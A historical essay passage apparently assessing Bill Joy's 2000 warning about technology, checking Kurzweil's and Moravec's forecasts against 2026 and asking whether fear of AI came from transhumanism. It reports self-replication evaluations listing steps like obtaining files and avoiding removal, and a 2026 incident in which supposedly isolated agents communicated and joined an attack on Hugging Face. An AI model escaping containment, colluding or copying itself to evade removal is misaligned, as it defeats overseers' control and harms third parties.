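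The call avoids most of the objections to Joy's proposal. It covers only one organism and leaves researchers free to make mirror-image molecules for medicines, so little useful research would be lost. It also came years before anyone was likely to make the organism. Unlike Joy, the scientists specified what evidence would change their minds. A government could still ignore them, but it would gain a weapon that might kill its own people too, much like the weapons Nixon gave up.

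Artificial intelligence is a harder case because so many people want it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it. Joy had wanted humanity to agree on where it was going, but he hadn't made public consent a condition for resuming research. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* also recommends closing off uncontrollable general AI and superintelligence while building many other kinds of AI as tools for people. Both proposals would restrict AI according to what a system can do, so they are narrower than a ban on robotics but much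 broader than one on mirror bacteria.

Verification remains the main dispute. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that verification makes limits on AI fundamentally different from earlier controls on dual-use technology. But the most powerful AI systems have turned out to need data centres, electricity and huge numbers of advanced chips, which are harder to hide than a programmer with a computer. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government track chip sales and use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Chips would give governments something to inspect, as uranium did, though inspections would be less useful if a new method of building AI needed far fewer chips.

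Limiting knowledge, as Joy wanted, also raises a legal problem he didn't discuss. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine whether the American government could classify AI research as secret. They conclude that the constitutional right to free speech may protect some algorithms and outputs but doesn't rule out regulation.

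## How have the forecasts and the warning held up by 2026?

A plan to restrict a technology assumes that the technology is coming, so Joy's case for restriction depends on how accurate the forecasts were. By October 2026, several of the dates that Kurzweil and Moravec gave had passed, and Joy's own date of 2030 was close enough to judge the trend.

### A million times as powerful

Joy expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, but he didn't say which operations to count. The choice matters because chips have improved far more at some kinds of arithmetic than at others. A good PC of 2000 ran at about 1 gigahertz, or a billion cycles a second. It could do about a billion calculations a second with 32-bit numbers, the usual precision for graphics, and perhaps four billion in programs that used its processor's special instructions.

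The table compares the lower figure with machines people could buy in 2026. The desktop contains Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. All speeds are peak rates, which real programs seldom reach.

| Machine and operation | Operations per second | Multiple of the PC of 2000 | Share of Kurzweil's brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop, 32-bit | About 4 trillion | 4,000 | 1/5,000 |
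| Laptop with an AI processor, 8-bit | About 40 trillion | 40,000 | 1/500 |
| Desktop with an RTX 5090, 32-bit | About 105 trillion | 105,000 | 1/190 |
| The same desktop, 4-bit | About 3,350 trillion | 3.4 million | 1/6 |

Doubling every 18 months for 25 years multiplies computing power by about 100,000, so the desktop was almost exactly on Joy's schedule in 32-bit arithmetic. The ordinary laptop fell short of that schedule by a factor of about 25. Joy wrote of machines built "in quantity", which fits the laptop better than an expensive card for gamers and researchers.

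The desktop has already passed a million in 4-bit arithmetic. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Nvidia's figure includes work that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. Arithmetic this imprecise would have been useless for most of what people did with computers in 2000, though it is often good enough to run the language models behind programs like ChatGPT.

Moravec's forecast has held up best. He estimated that the brain performs 100 trillion instructions a second, and predicted that home computers costing about $1,000, or roughly $2,000 in today's money, would match it before 2030. Graphics cards now reach about that speed. Their calculations aren't quite the general-purpose instructions he counted, and a card needs a computer around it, but he was about right on both the scale and the date.

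Kurzweil forecast that a desktop computer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second between 2020 and 2025, but desktops fall short of that even on the most generous count. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared his figure with an iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations a second. It said the iMac fell short by a factor of about 1,000, but the factor is closer to 1,800.

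Kurzweil was right at first. He expected $1,000 to buy a trillion calculations a second in 2009, and that year ATI's Radeon HD 5870, a $379 graphics card, did more than two trillion. But 32-bit calculations per dollar of list price rose only about sevenfold in the 15 years between that card and the RTX 5090, while doubling every year would have multiplied them by more than 30,000.

Kurzweil's yearly doubling depended partly on transistors becoming twice as fast every two years, a trend that ended in the mid-2000s. Until then, engineers could lower the voltage whenever they shrank a transistor, so smaller transistors switched faster without overheating the chip. Clock speeds stalled once engineers could barely lower the voltage any further. A fast PC in 2026 runs at 5 or 6 gigahertz, whereas Kurzweil's rule would have given about 8,000.

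Luu recalls in *Futurist predictions* that when Kurzweil was writing, engineers expected this so widely that undergraduate classes discussed it. Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by studying the shape of the curve and ignoring the mechanism behind it. The curve was also doubtful, because its upward bend came partly from a very old data point from before silicon chips.

### Light instead of molecules

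Joy was right that computers would keep improving after 2010, but wrong that molecular electronics would make this possible. Chipmakers instead kept improving lithography, which uses light to project a circuit's pattern onto silicon. They combined several exposures to draw finer details, and changed the shape of the transistor to control its current better. From about 2019 they also used extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, less than a tenth of the previous 193. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotube circuits to be common by 2019, but they did not replace silicon either.

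Joy's hopes for molecular electronics had some basis. In July 1999, researchers at Hewlett-Packard and the University of California, Los Angeles, reported simple logic circuits that used a layer of switchable molecules between crossed wires. In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, claimed to have made transistors from single molecules. Other physicists noticed that graphs from different experiments contained identical random noise, which practically never happens by chance. A committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford examined 24 allegations against Schön and in September 2002 found misconduct in 16 of them. Bell Labs dismissed him, and journals withdrew more than 20 of his papers.

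Schön can't have misled Joy, whose essay came out before the claims about single molecules. The fraud hurt the field's reputation, but the field failed more because of problems found in honest research. In some devices, the switching came from the metal contacts and not from the molecules. In 2007 a team from Caltech and UCLA built a very dense molecular memory of 160,000 bits, but many of its switches were defective and the others soon wore out. Silicon kept getting better, so companies had little reason to pay for a replacement.

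The profits that Joy had expected to help pay for assemblers therefore never came.

### How many of Kurzweil's predictions came true?

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years away from coming true, which he considered fair because he had specified his predictions by decade.

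Kurzweil also read his own wording generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. His prediction of a translating telephone is easier to defend. Translation apps for phones arrived in the second half of 2009, just in time, although it is doubtful that people "commonly" used them.

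In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the statements they assessed, they rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

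One problem in scoring the forecasts is how to divide the text into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, but complained that the second was trivial. Many predictions also depend on the same trend, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, though he conceded that he had no good way to estimate what chance would give.

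He repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers, who made about 3,000 judgements on 105 statements about 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they rated only 12 per cent as true, 12 per cent as weakly true, 15 per cent as weakly false and 52 per cent as false, and couldn't decide on the rest. They were unanimous on just five statements, all of which they marked false. All five were about virtual contact so convincing that people could mistake it for the real thing or even prefer it. The second-best rating went to a prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a major political issue, which was far from obvious in 1999.

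Luu gave Kurzweil a lower score, 7 per cent, after checking a list of his predictions on Wikipedia that an admirer had cited alongside the claim of 86 per cent accuracy. This set of predictions differed from Armstrong's, so the two results aren't directly comparable. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argued that the predictions are too loosely worded to score, which would explain some of the range in scores.

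Kurzweil's forecast for life expectancy failed more clearly, because the figures are easy to look up. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a full year every year. According to Luu, the actual annual gain at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's results looked through Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and concluded that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had all become good within the previous few years, which ordinary extrapolation from the methods of 1999 would not have predicted. Critics such as Holland and Lanier had expected nearly the opposite, since they doubted his software forecasts most.

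### Where the 2029 date stands

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that artificial intelligence will reach the human level by 2029, which he still expected in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test, in which it must convince judges in a typed conversation that it is human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time in five-minute tests. The rules of the bet require two-hour interviews, which are much harder.

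Results from 2026 make the date look far more plausible than it did in 2000:

- GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The best score in July 2025, on an earlier version of the collection, was about 5 per cent.
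- METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task would take a skilled person and how often a model completes it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it credited an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a success rate of about one half on tasks of at least 16 hours, mostly in software.
- ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported 62.7 per cent for Astra on its standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The best system in March had scored about half a per cent.

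High scores on tests don't show that a machine can do everything a person can do, and forecasters still disagree widely about when one will. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first "general AI system" in October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert said 2050, but for a stricter standard that covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Kurzweil's date is earlier than both of these, but it is no longer eccentric.

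Kurzweil was only partly right about how AI would develop. His main plan, copying the brain, contributed little. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons; a human brain has about 86 billion. His other suggestion, neural networks that learn by reading, is fairly close to how companies build language models.

Kurzweil and Moravec based their dates on what a cheap computer could do, which turned out to be the wrong measure. Companies now spend far more on training a single model than the $20 million that Moravec thought too much for one artificial person, because they can run many copies of the model and sell its work to millions of customers.

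### Robots that clean floors

Moravec expected that before 2010 a vacuum cleaner would be able to explore a home by itself and empty its own dust. iRobot's first Roomba, in 2002, had no map and changed direction when it bumped into things. Neato's XV-11, which went on sale in 2010, used a laser to map each room, cleaned in straight lines and returned to its charger. Cleaners that could also empty themselves came about eight years later, so the forecast was close on mapping but well off on self-emptying.

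The next step in his plan, from simple robots to the lizard-like and mouse-like generations, failed. iRobot sold more than 50 million robots and still filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Robot vacuum cleaners became much better at cleaning floors, but they didn't develop into robots for other chores. One of the more ambitious 2025 models, from the Chinese company Roborock, has an arm that can pick up a sock.

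General-purpose household robots are only now reaching customers, and they didn't develop from vacuum cleaners. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. NEO does some chores by itself, but a company employee can control it remotely for those it hasn't learned, seeing the home through its cameras. The American company Figure says its humanoids spent months loading metal parts at a BMW plant. These machines learn from examples, as Moravec expected his second generation of robots to do by about 2020, but a robot that needs a remote operator for some chores is less independent than a mouse.

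Moravec himself had explained why robots might lag behind. In *Mind Children* he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Programs can now solve difficult mathematical problems, but robots still struggle with laundry. That fits the paradox much better than it fits his forecast of four generations of robots, in which abstract reasoning comes last.

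The order also matters for Joy's argument, because he imagined intelligent robots that would multiply in the physical world, while the most capable systems of 2026 are programs that act mainly through computer networks.

### No assemblers, no goo

Nobody has built the assembler that Joy thought quite likely by about 2020, and grey goo has not become a threat. Pethokoukis writes in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that the kind of nanomachines Joy described are still only a science fiction cliché. Commercial nanotechnology consists mostly of very small particles in products such as waterproof fabrics, scratch-resistant coatings and engine lubricants.

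The closest thing to a new kind of self-copying machine is made of living cells. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that small clusters of frog cells could push loose cells in a dish into piles, which then developed into similar clusters. But the researchers had to supply the loose cells, and the copying stopped after a few generations, so the clusters are very far from a machine that could feed on the biosphere.

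Pethokoukis suggests that Joy may be one reason assemblers don't exist. The American nanotechnology programme never pursued Drexler's vision, possibly because of the dangers Joy described. Pethokoukis quotes the economist Eli Dourado's estimate that if nanotechnology had a 1 per cent chance of doubling the world's economic output, getting it a year earlier would be worth about a trillion dollars.

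The timing only partly supports this suggestion. President Clinton announced the programme in January 2000, before the essay came out, and chemists like Smalley had their own reasons for rejecting assemblers. If the chemists were right, no workable technology was delayed.

### Knowledge and laboratory skill

Joy's prediction about individuals who could kill on a mass scale soon seemed to come partly true. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a single person, as Joy feared, but he worked in a military laboratory, which Moravec had called the most likely source. Anthrax also doesn't spread from person to person,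 so the attack lacked the self-replication that worried Joy most.

The claim that knowledge alone would be enough was harder to test. Hong and colleagues came close in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. One group could use the internet and the language models of mid-2025, and the other only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other.

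These percentages correspond to four people and five people, so the difference means nothing. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI might raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit. The most important result for Joy's argument may be how badly both groups did. More than nine in ten participants failed, even with access to an enormous amount of published knowledge. Joy left out the practical skill that laboratory work takes, which people don't get from reading.

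The trial is much less reassuring about trained people, such as the vengeful molecular biologist in Herbert's novel. The models of 2026 are also considerably stronger than those in the trial, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with them.

AI developers have become more worried. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) went further, stating that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Developers know their models best, though they have a commercial interest in how those models are seen.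 The 2026 statement is about groups with money and equipment, so it supports a somewhat different fear from Joy's, which was of a lone madman.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested Moravec's reply that the world would mobilise against a new disease. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, much faster than for any earlier vaccine. The World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory accident. Moravec was right about the mobilisation, but the death toll suggests how much harm a disease can do before a cure arrives, even when nobody designed it to kill.

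### Copies in the network

Joy probably underestimated the danger most when he dismissed replication inside a computer network as "a nuisance". Self-copying programs have since caused serious damage without any intelligence of their own. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, about 1,000 of them by analysts' estimates. In 2017 NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world within hours and crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

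Researchers have since tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two openly available models the tools to control a computer and told them to replicate. Meta's model created a working, separate copy in 50 per cent of the trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. These results are less alarming than they sound, because the models' files were already on the computer, and copying files and starting a program is routine work.

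The UK AI Security Institute tested a longer chain of steps in *RepliBench* (April 2025). To spread on its own, an AI system would have to obtain its own files, get money and computers, install itself there and avoid removal. The institute divided these abilities into 20 groups of tasks. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on more than half the tasks in 15 groups, and on more than half of the hardest versions in 9. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, but were improving fast and could soon have the missing skills.

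Both evaluations used older, less capable models, so they probably understate what AI systems can do in 2026. Size is still an obstacle. NotPetya could run on almost any office PC, but the most powerful AI systems need expensive servers, whose owners would probably notice unauthorized use. Smaller models can run on a home computer but are less capable.

An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can do harm in a computer network without copying themselves. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running all the agents itself, so containment failed but the agents did not self-replicate. The episode still fits Joy's distrust of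 safeguards, and it happened in a computer network, where he had expected the least harm.

### Looking back at the essay

*Wired* returned to Joy's essay in March 2008 for the magazine's fifteenth anniversary. In *Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer*, Lucas Graves reported that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had not advanced far enough to make Joy's scenario real. This was true, but eight years was a short time for a forecast that looked ahead to 2030.

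Pethokoukis, who wants faster technological progress and seems to have written his article in spring 2024, denies that Joy's essay was prescient. He sees it as evidence of how confident people were in 2000 that the technology boom would continue, and says that decade's optimism ended when the essay was published. He finds gene editing more promising than scary, and thinks AI had only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate about its effects. His verdict on nanotechnology still holds, but his verdict on AI soon became outdated, since the test results and the Hugging Face attack came later.

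Joy has moved on to other work, including investing in clean energy at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. *50 Years of Advancements*, a notice from the Berkeley student group CSGE for a talk he gave on computing from 1975 to 2025, says that he wrote the *Wired* essay and is an unpaid adviser to an AI company in which he has invested. Its summary of the talk covers programming languages, climate change and the future of AI computing. The summary doesn't mention any danger from AI, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so it is poor evidence that he has changed his mind.

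## Does Joy's warning show that fear of AI arose independently of transhumanism?

Joy's warning is mixed evidence on whether fear of advanced AI arose independently of transhumanism. He was an engineer who did not want to live forever or become a machine, which suggests that mainstream technologists became afraid on their own. But he learned about the robots he feared from Kurzweil and Moravec, who shared many of the transhumanists' hopes. He came to his fear of engineered disease much more independently than his fear of intelligent machines.

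### Two histories of one fear

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru hold the best-known version of the view that fear of AI came from transhumanists. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a sudden leap in technology, perhaps from machines that improve themselves, and cosmists expect people to merge with machines and spread through the universe. The last three are newer movements devoted, respectively, to clear reasoning, doing the most good and the far future.

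In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres explains how these ideologies led to fear. Enthusiasts hoped that superintelligent machines would bring abundance, immortality and the settlement of space. As the machines seemed to get closer, some began to worry that they would kill everyone and ruin the utopia. On this account, the people who warn of extinction and the people who want to develop AI faster disagree about how likely extinction is but share a worldview.

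Gebru and Torres's academic paper is mostly about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They describe it that way on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of Gebru's research institute, DAIR. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the paper's argument as a link from that goal, through transhumanism, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Someone could accept this explanation of why companies want AGI and still think that the fear of AI had other sources.

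Torres once believed in these ideas and now campaigns against them. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres told Midlane (2025) that the purpose of Torres's podcast was to destroy the TESCREAL movement, then called this "a bit too grandiose". The science writer Adam Becker criticised the same circles in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). By contrast, Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Brennan grants that it can help readers who encounter a writer like Yudkowsky without knowing about transhumanism, but complains that Torres often blurs important distinctions.

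The rival history begins with mainstream science. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes "concerned scientists" who warned politicians and the public about dangers in their own fields. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the Pugwash conferences followed in 1957. In this history, transhumanists appear only in the early 2000s, when they shaped the first wave of an academic field devoted to human extinction.

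Torres, who co-wrote this history, also lists "ultra-intelligent" machines among the worries that appeared during the Cold War, decades before the Extropians, in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023). The two histories are compatible if mainstream scientists had the worry first and transhumanists later built a movement around it. Joy's essay came out in 2000, just as the mainstream scientists' worry was giving way to the transhumanist movement.

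Some scholars trace the fear to religion instead. Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and others had brought Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world into robotics. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, considers the warnings more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties" than as a guide to policy. Joy's essay offers some support, since he writes of Eden, Pandora's boxes and a Faustian bargain. These old stories may explain why such warnings grip people, but they don't show that the warnings are wrong. They also don't show which group influenced the other, since engineers and Extropians both grew up with them.

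### The company Joy keeps

Writers have grouped Joy with very different people. *The Invisible Future* puts him beside Einstein and Oppenheimer. Salon's *Can we clean up the mess we've created* (2021) pairs him with the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century. The article is about "dual-use" technology, which can do great good or great harm, and AI is only one example. Torres titles a chapter of *Human Extinction* "The Perfection of Evil", which seems to echo Joy's phrase "the further perfection of extreme evil".

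Others group Joy with the futurists. *The End of the World*, a computer scientist's reading list, places his essay right after one by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. In *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen*, Reynolds (2010) noted that Joy's essay was on the reading list for the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and called it the only cautious entry.

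The TESCREAL account has no obvious place for Joy. In Torres's version, people who fear AI fear losing a utopia they want, and the longtermists among them care most about the trillions of future people who would never exist. Joy, by contrast, wanted to keep the ordinary human life people already had. In Truthdig, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. Kurzweil easily qualifies, but Joy would qualify only if reading and quoting adherents of those ideologies counts as a link.

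### Three tests of independence

Where a writer puts Joy depends on which part of his essay the writer had in mind. Three tests make the question more precise:

1. **Exposure:** Had he met the other group's ideas before he reached his own conclusion?
2. **Need:** Did his premises depend on those ideas, or could he support them from other sources?
3. **Counterfactual:** Would he probably have reached the same conclusion if he had never met them?

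Exposure is the easiest to check but proves the least, because people can read an argument without being influenced by it. Citations are an imperfect guide even to exposure. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traces how academics came to discuss whether machines deserve moral consideration. Harris was more likely to cover a work in detail if it seemed independent, for instance because it cited no earlier work on the subject or added a new perspective. He found that researchers often seemed unaware of one another, which shows that several people can arrive at an idea separately. But a writer can also absorb an idea from colleagues or films and have nothing to cite.

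The counterfactual test is the most important and the hardest to apply. Nobody can know what Joy would have come to believe without that evening in the hotel bar, but his earlier beliefs are a fair guide.

### Joy's robots fail all three

Joy's own account supports the view that his fear of AI depended on transhumanism. He writes that he can date his unease "to the day I met Ray Kurzweil". Of his years programming at Berkeley, he says he "saw no robots here, or anywhere near". When he finally considers that his own work might help to replace the human species, he calls it "a new idea".

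Joy's premises also depended on the forecasters. As the table of premises showed, he had his own reasons to expect faster computers, but he relied on Kurzweil and Moravec for the claim that such computers would make intelligent robots possible. He also took from Moravec the main explanation of how robots would displace people.

Someone could reply that Joy would have come to fear AI without Kurzweil. Hasslacher, a physicist, told him about molecular electronics, and an engineer who expects computers a million times as powerful may well wonder what they will do. But Joy had already faced almost that question in his 1989 talk on a trillion processors, and by then he had also read Drexler, who discusses artificial intelligence at length. Neither the prospect of enormous computing power nor Drexler's book had frightened him. He seems to have become afraid when Kurzweil, an inventor he respected,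 gave a date for thinking machines.

Joy had long known from fiction that robots could be frightening. He had read Asimov as a teenager and knew the Borg from *Star Trek*, and he asks in the essay why such stories hadn't worried him earlier. Kurzweil persuaded him to take the fear seriously. If Kurzweil hadn't, Lanier's colleagues might have done so a few years later, since so many of them apparently expected the same upheaval, but Joy would still have borrowed the fear from someone else.

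### Where he could have managed alone

The case for independence is much stronger for engineered disease. Joy had met Drexler's and Kurzweil's ideas, so he fails the exposure test here too, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He cites a popular history of new diseases for his point about drug resistance, and a talk on biological weapons that Meselson gave to the American Academy in January 1999. His picture of the attacker came from Herbert's novel and from Kaczynski. He found the Kaczynski passage in Kurzweil's book, but American newspaper readers already knew about the Unabomber.

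Max More dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger, so Joy is very unlikely to have learned to fear it from the circle More led. Transhumanists and their allies were divided on the danger, however, since Kurzweil took it seriously. Still, Joy could probably have written the biological part of his warning without any of them.

Joy's proposed response to the dangers, relinquishment, also came from the concerned scientists. It continued the arms control work that physicists had begun before he was born. He noted that the *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock stood at nine minutes to midnight, and asked the American Academy to extend its work with the Pugwash conferences to the new technologies. He also quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that some civilisations on other planets "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish.

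Joy's engineering experience also matters, but less than he suggests. Decades of working with unreliable software gave him reason to expect any safeguard to fail, but not to expect intelligent machines.

Kurzweil and Moravec looked forward to the future they described, and Joy was appalled by it. His judgement was independent, but it added no evidence that the machines were coming, because he relied on their forecasts. People who cite Joy to show that two groups separately discovered the danger of AI are counting those forecasts twice.

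### Was Moravec an outsider?

Moravec belonged to both mainstream science and transhumanism, though the argument so far assumes that people belong to one or the other. Joy introduces him as "one of the leaders in robotics research" and a founder of the world's largest robotics research programme. He had also published in the transhumanists' journal and in the proceedings of an Extropy Institute conference. *Mind Children* came out in 1988, the year *Extropy* first appeared, so Moravec can't have learned his forecast from the magazine. If Joy borrowed from Moravec, his source was a senior academic roboticist whose ideas the Extropians had also taken up.

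Kurzweil's position in 1999 is less clear. His views were plainly transhumanist, since he wanted people to merge with machines, but there is no good evidence that he belonged to a transhumanist organisation at the time. More's reply to Joy suggests that he didn't. More writes "we" about the Extropians and praises Kurzweil's "brilliant clarity", but never claims him as a colleague. Kurzweil and the Extropians were friendly soon afterwards, and Kurzweil's website republished the reply in February 2001.

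The historian Patrick McCray (2012) gives a reason why the line is so hard to draw. He argues that the people who promoted space colonies, artificial intelligence, life extension and nanotechnology in California were continuing an older engineering tradition, which valued mechanical progress and industrial growth. In *The Visioneers*, he follows two of them, Drexler and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed space colonies. *Why the future needs Bill Joy* gives a small example of O'Neill's influence. Its author recalls that in 1978 O'Neill's ideas rescued him from the despair caused by the Club of Rome's report on the limits to growth. For someone like him, who was an engineer first, nanotechnology offered more of what he already wanted.

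If McCray is right, engineers and transhumanists belong to the same intellectual lineage, so it makes little sense to ask which of them the fear came from. We can still ask whether a particular person took a particular claim from someone else, and Joy did take his claim about intelligent robots from someone else.

### "This is nothing new"

More was annoyed that Joy seemed to have read so little. In the Extropy Institute's reply, he writes that "a little research" would have shown Joy that Extropians and other transhumanists had already addressed "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI". He adds that nobody at the institute had heard from Joy before the essay appeared.

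More was careless himself. He writes that Joy overheard Kurzweil and Moravec, but the other man in the bar was Searle. He also claims that Joy never discusses Kurzweil's idea of merging with machines. In fact, Joy asks whether people who had moved into machines would still be human, and he discussed the subject with Danny Hillis over dinner.

Joy anticipated this complaint. He writes that when he pressed people who knew about the dangers, they answered that "this is nothing new" and that experts had already written about it. He asked in return whether the warnings had reached anyone. This fairly defends his decision to write for a large magazine, but it is a weak excuse for not having read the experts.

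The most substantial piece he would have found was probably Vinge's 1993 essay, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within 30 years, doubted that anyone could keep it confined, and named human extinction as one possible result. He would have found little else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known writer on the subject, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build such a machine sooner, and published his long treatment of "friendly AI" only in 2001. More himself conceded that runaway AI had received less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because AI "seems to move further away every time we take a step forward".

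It is partly true that Joy adopted the forecasters' timeline without their safety thinking. He had read Drexler's proposals and Moravec's plan for laws that would keep robot companies obedient, but was unimpressed by both. He mainly missed a question that later became central to the field, which is why a machine would want something that people don't want. Joy never explains why his robots would escape control. Reading the Extropians' mailing list for a few weeks might have made him notice the gap, but he would not have found a solution there. More himself advised absorbing the machines before they could become rivals, which he compared to Microsoft's strategy of "embrace and extend".

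More's complaint also weakens the case that Joy's fear came from transhumanism. If More was right, Joy had taken his forecasts from two books and had hardly any contact with the organised movement. More had a motive to make Joy look ignorant, but he didn't claim credit for Joy's ideas, though he had just as much reason to do so.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

The older warnings pass the tests much more easily. In a 1951 talk, Turing said machines would probably outstrip human abilities soon after they began to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He worked from his own theory of computing, and the only earlier work he named on such a takeover was Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Beard and Torres trace the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to Butler's 1863 essay "Darwin Amongst the Machines". Joy quotes a history with almost the same title,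 so he was closer to this tradition than his notes suggest.

Wiener reasoned from the study of control. In a 1960 passage that Harris quotes, he observed that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that a more intelligent slave insists more on having his own way. This is close to the modern worry about AI, and it requires no forecast of computing power. Wiener also tried relinquishment on a small scale in 1947, when he publicly refused to give a copy of his wartime research to an engineer working on missiles.

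Good had worked with Turing during the war, so his ideas were not independent of Turing's. In 1965 he added the argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also wrote that human survival depended on building one soon. In an autobiographical note of 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

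None of the three could have learned from the Extropians, who appeared decades later. Some transhumanist hopes were older, since British scientists such as J. D. Bernal were imagining mechanical bodies in the 1920s, but the three men's arguments don't depend on those hopes. The influence went in the other direction, since Vinge quotes Good's argument at length. Joy may therefore have inherited a mainstream idea that enthusiasts had passed on.

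### Two professors who built the machines

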